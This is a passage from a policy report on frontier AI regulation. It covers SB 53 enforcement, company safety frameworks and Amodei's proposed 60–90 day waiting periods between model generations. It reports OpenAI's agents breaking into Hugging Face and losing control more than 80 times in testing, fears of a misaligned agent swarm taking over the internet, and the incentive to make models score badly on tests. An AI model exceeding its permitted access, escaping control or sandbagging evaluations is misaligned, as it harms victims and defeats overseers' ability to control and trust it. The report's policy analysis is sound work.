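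| Time to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Start | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | The higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Neither California nor New York sets a level of danger at which a company must stop. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest proposals failed, while modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law.

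California's lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill, according to the Assembly's analysis. A $1 million fine is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in just over $500 million, and it is trivial for OpenAI. Bad publicity and the risk of a lawsuit probably do more than the fine to make companies comply.

### Enforcement so far

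The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated the law and its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan (2026) that the company was "confident in our compliance". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording in the framework before the release. Its founder called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is" (Fortune, 2026).

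The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing state law. By early December 2026, California did not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-in at Hugging Face, but under laws older than SB 53. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its internal policies. It also says OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, and that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The maximum fine under SB 53 is 400 times that amount.

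OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI company has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

California is probably using the older laws partly because SB 53's framework duties concern catastrophes, and the break-in caused nowhere near 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The older laws also let the state seek an injunction to change how OpenAI tests its models, which could matter far more than a fine. If California wins, companies will know that their public statements about safety can be enforced even where SB 53 does not apply.

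Enforcement under SB 53 depends on someone noticing a violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the law for having no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. The Midas Project could find a possible violation because OpenAI had published both its framework and its test results. An outsider would be much less likely to notice that a company had skipped a safeguard on an internal model. SB 53 does protect whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to report such a lapse.

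### Does legal force make thresholds vaguer?

SB 53 punishes a company for breaking its own rules but does not require those rules to be strict, so the safest framework for a company is one that nobody can prove it broke. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex made this obvious, since unclear wording gave OpenAI its defence. The threat of a fine also adds to the incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, which Williams and Freund saw in Anthropic's older policy.

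OpenAI is one of the few companies whose published documents allow a direct test, because it kept its voluntary Preparedness Framework when it wrote the one required by law.

| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
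| Top level for cyberattacks | New attacks on well-defended systems without human help | Almost the same wording |
| Top level for self-improvement | A superhuman research agent, or progress five times as fast for several months | Part of loss of control, with no figure for the speed of progress |
| If a model reaches the top level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified the safeguards | Continue if OpenAI judges the remaining risk acceptable |

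The cyberattack threshold is no vaguer in the legal document, and it covers a broader range of harm because the law sets a lower bar. But OpenAI left out of it both its only numerical test for self-improvement and the duty to halt. OpenAI also writes that it "may" ask outside experts for advice and "may from time to time" run quick tests between full assessments, whereas under the code companies "will" run such tests at appropriate points.

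This is modest evidence that legal force weakens companies' commitments more than their descriptions of the danger. It comes from one company, and there are other explanations. For example, the EU code's loss-of-control category is broader than self-improvement, so a test of research speed fits it less well.

Anthropic also keeps two documents, a voluntary policy and a legal document under SB 53. When it announced the legal document shortly before SB 53 took effect, it praised the law for ensuring that companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic openly dropped the voluntary policy's promise to pause. SB 53 would have allowed the same change to the legal document as long as Anthropic published the change and its reasons.

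Splitting the documents lets a company set ambitious goals in the voluntary one without risking a fine if it falls short. But regulators then can't enforce the promises people most want to rely on. Anthropic and OpenAI could reduce this problem by publishing a list of every commitment in the voluntary document that is missing from the legal one, with a reason for each omission.

Lawmakers can also limit vagueness by specifying what a threshold must contain. The EU code requires measurable tiers, a description of the safeguards at each one and a justification that the AI Office can question. California and New York could add a similar requirement without choosing the thresholds themselves. They could also require each company to publish the test results that would make it treat a threshold as crossed, a rule that would have prevented much of the dispute between The Midas Project and OpenAI.

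## Proposals for waiting periods between model generations

The EU's code and the American state laws require companies to act at a set level of capability or by a set date. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a rule that depends on neither. His outline for a federal law, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), would make a company that trained a much stronger model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Applying the rule would only require establishing that the new model is much stronger than the last, without forecasting when dangerous abilities will arrive or proving that the model has them.

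### From an open letter to an outline for Congress

The current debate began with *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, it launched with 1,134 signers from the leading companies, including chief executives and chief scientists. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would need, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask for a slowdown itself. Zvi strongly endorsed their narrower request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

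The US government was already holding models back that summer, without published rules. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) recounts that an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days and that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages over two weeks. An executive order in June called for a framework giving the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. Such a review delays sales, but the company can keep using the model in its own research.

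On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued for slowing down because AI had been speeding up AI research since about the summer and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. Researchers can learn much more from current models, so he believed that even "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrived could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, then coordinating among democracies, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments.

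On 29 September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Amodei's November outline would make similar rules compulsory for frontier companies. The table draws on his essay and the fuller summary in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

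| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and public reports of serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with power to block releases, training or internal use |
| Embedded evaluators | Access for outsiders roughly equal to an employee's |
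| Speed limit | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially |
| Pacing | A block on models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety |

The last principle is an ordinary if-then rule, and Amodei gave no values for its thresholds.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. It also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei presents both as experiments, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the 14-day wait could get longer over time.

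### What 60 to 90 days buys

METR's estimate that time horizons double every 3.6 months gives a rough measure of the wait.

| Wait | Growth at that pace | A 27-hour time horizon would become |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.1 times | About 30 hours |
| 60 days | 1.5 times | 39 hours |
| 90 days | 1.8 times | 48 hours |

If progress stops during the waiting period, the wait postpones the capability growth that would have occurred in that time. If progress continues, the company's next model could pull ahead by that amount while testers are still examining the current one. The most important assumption is therefore whether research inside the company stops.

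Amodei's proposal would let researchers keep training new models during the waiting period, with help from the previous model. Suppose research runs at 1.8 times its normal pace with the old model and would run at twice the normal pace with the new one. In a 60-day wait, the company does 108 normal days' worth of research instead of 120. Once it can use the new model, it makes up the missing 12 days' worth in 6 days, so the wait delays its research by only 6 days.

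| Pace with the old model | Pace with the new model | Delay from a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times normal | 2 times normal | 6 days |
| 2 times normal | 3 times normal | 20 days |
| 2 times normal | 6 times normal | 40 days |
| Research stops | Any | 60 days |

The wait therefore has the most effect when each model speeds up research far more than the last. This fits the purpose Amodei gives it when he compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. But the wait has little effect in the early stages, when there is still time to prepare.

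The difference between short and long waits adds up over several generations. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström supposes that there would be six more generations of Claude between the take-off of self-improvement and the capability level he fears. Stopping all research for 60 to 90 days each time would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra time Amodei wanted in September. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 12 weeks.

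Simulations that let research continue produce much shorter delays. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. For earlier milestones, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. He generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

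Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is weak confirmation. The result is still plausible, because the old AI model is only slightly less capable than the new one. If each day of waiting kept adding about two days of delay, as in the 60-day simulation, a year of delay would require waiting about six months. The wait would probably have to be longer, because each day added less delay with a 60-day wait than with a 14-day wait.

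The six-week postponement of pretraining has the same weakness. Lifland's modelling suggests that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic's smaller research projects continue in the meantime.

When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, its teams replaced about 85 percent of the lost computing power by moving work to other models. Lifland would therefore rather limit the total computing power a company can use for AI research, which would slow the work whichever model the company uses. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to such caps.

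### How long safety work has taken

A waiting period is also meant to give people time to test a model and protect against it. The cases from 2025 and 2026 suggest how much of that work they could finish during the wait.

| Work | Time |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's halt after a research model gained internet access | 11 days |
| OpenAI's path from first doubts about Astra to release | 27 days |
| METR's study of AI research at Anthropic | 11 weeks |
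| Anthropic's delay of Mythos-class models while it strengthened cyber safeguards | About 4 months |
| Time until Anthropic found that its classifiers were not running on contractors' conversations | 11 months |

A 60-day wait would have covered OpenAI's work on Astra, and a 90-day wait would have covered METR's study, but neither would have been long enough for Mythos. The Astra figure also understates the time needed, because OpenAI had begun strengthening its cyber protections months earlier. The proposed wait is long enough for a serious evaluation but not for building a major safeguard from scratch. Fourteen days is too short for most outside testing.

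In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), the LessWrong user annawang proposes a waiting period that starts at 10 days and possibly rises to 90, because problems with swarms of agents, long tasks and memory take longer to appear in tests.

A fixed wait also ends whether or not the tests went well. If testers found something alarming on day 59, a company could begin using the model on day 61 unless the government blocked internal use, which Amodei's outline gives it the power to do. It would be safer to end the wait only when the evaluators have reported, with 60 days as the minimum, so that a company could not start using a model before its tests were finished.

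### Deciding when a model is much stronger

The wait applies only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", and the proposal does not define the phrase. If testers compared each model with the one just before it, a company could avoid every wait by improving in small steps. After three successive improvements of 30 percent, the newest model would be 2.2 times as capable as the original.

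annawang's version closes this gap by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait. It covers a whole family of models as soon as any saved version, or checkpoint, is substantially more capable, and penalises a developer that wrongly claims an exemption. It also has a minimum level of capability, so that harmless small models are exempt.

Someone still has to choose the capability measure. De Mooy suggests that the government publish a simple screen for pre-release reviews, much as export rules have long listed key lengths for encryption, but keep its detailed tests secret. A similar screen would also work for waiting periods. But developers' models soon reach top scores on published tests, and a company would have a reason to let its model score badly, so evaluators would need to see more than the scores.

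The effect of a waiting period also depends on when it starts. If it starts at the first checkpoint, most of it could pass before the company finishes the model, and testers would have spent that time studying a weaker version. If it starts at the final checkpoint, every late correction could restart it, which would discourage companies from fixing problems.

### Checking that the company waited

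Nobody outside Anthropic can currently verify either of its delays. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that outsiders never saw the original November date for pretraining and will not see the day it begins. The company's stock-market filing of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. The blogger believes the schedule did change, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but adds that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready.

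annawang's solution is for the developer to give an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and to count the days from then. The hash proves that those weights existed by a certain date. It doesn't show whether anyone has been using them, so the auditor would also need usage records. Anthropic's prototype for verifying which weights produced an output could help here, if outsiders were allowed to run it.

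The exemption for safety work is harder to police, because learning why a model fails at long tasks can help people improve the model as well as monitor it. Embedded evaluators could look at what researchers do with a model, but Zvi finds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not provided the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

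Evaluators also need to be independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that METR's funders have personal ties to Anthropic's leadership, and that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. METR did publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic, but a government fee on all frontier companies would be a better way to pay for evaluations.

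### Why Anthropic wants its rivals to wait too

Anthropic will wait 14 days even if other companies do not, but it wants a law in place before any company has to wait 60 days. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) reported that the companies increasingly agreed they might need to slow down, but that none could risk doing so alone. Anthropic gave the same reason when it withdrew its promise to pause. Amodei adds that a single company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone, which voluntary promises by the others cannot prevent.

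The argument is sound for a wait that really slows research, but less convincing for the wait he proposes. If a 60-day wait delays a company's progress by only 6 to 20 days per generation, Anthropic could probably manage a wait of more than 14 days by itself. If the delay is much longer, competition is a good reason to want a law, but 14 days is then a very small part of what Anthropic thinks is needed.

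Companies cannot easily agree among themselves to wait between model generations, because US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back products. Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination would need government support. He asked for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

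Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for companies to share test methods. It would help much less with an agreement to delay research, because such an agreement restricts competition whatever its motive. If Congress imposed the waiting period, companies would not need an agreement.

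### China and the American lead

A US law would not bind Chinese developers. President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

The estimates in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put Chinese models about six or seven months behind American ones. If a 60-day rule delayed American companies by four months in total and didn't delay Chinese companies, most of that lead would disappear.

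But Chinese companies would probably slow down too, because they learn from American models. They train on those models' answers, buy the same training data later at lower prices, and copy methods that others have proved. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind. It concludes that the US would lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it, by limiting the use of AI for research, and would lose even less by holding back releases.

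Amodei's rule restricts how a company uses a new model in research, but not when it sells the model. A company could offer the model to customers during the waiting period, and foreign developers could start learning from it before the company's own researchers were allowed to use it. Delaying the release for the same period would fix this, but the company would lose some revenue.

### Regulatory capture, or too little too late

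Other company heads have supported the general aim more than the waiting period itself. Altman agreed in September that the industry should pace frontier development, and OpenAI promised to accept embedded evaluators. On 30 November, he and Greg Brockman instead proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with safeguards required before each further step. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that they also want common standards so that careful companies do not lose out. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

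Elon Musk backed Amodei but thought research was unlikely to slow, and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would not affect the self-improvement loop.

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large companies can absorb fixed costs that would ruin makers of small custom models, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) reports that in September he had told the companies they could slow down if they wished but should ask for nothing in return, and had said that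 product liability should discipline them.

Audits and embedded evaluators are fixed costs, so Sacks has a point about new companies trying to reach the frontier. His point about small custom models is weaker, because Amodei would exempt smaller developers. Unlike the rest of the plan, the waiting period would hold back the leaders and help everyone behind them if it applied only to models that advance the frontier, as it does in Anthropic's version. Amodei also wants to keep liability, but it compensates for harm afterwards, which is little use after a catastrophe the company could never pay for.

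Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues recommend preparing now by giving the government more information about automated research and developing ways to verify agreements. If that research later passed a danger threshold, they would encourage companies to move resources to safer work.

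People who want a full stop consider the plan far too weak. Häggström compares it to slowing a car slightly in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Ya Libnan reports that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic also want their companies to stop training new models.

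Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not get ahead, that the benefits of AI are great, and that companies can build it safely. Zvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. Of these arguments, only the one about authoritarian states depends on what other countries do, so if Amodei would still refuse, a treaty with China would not change his position.
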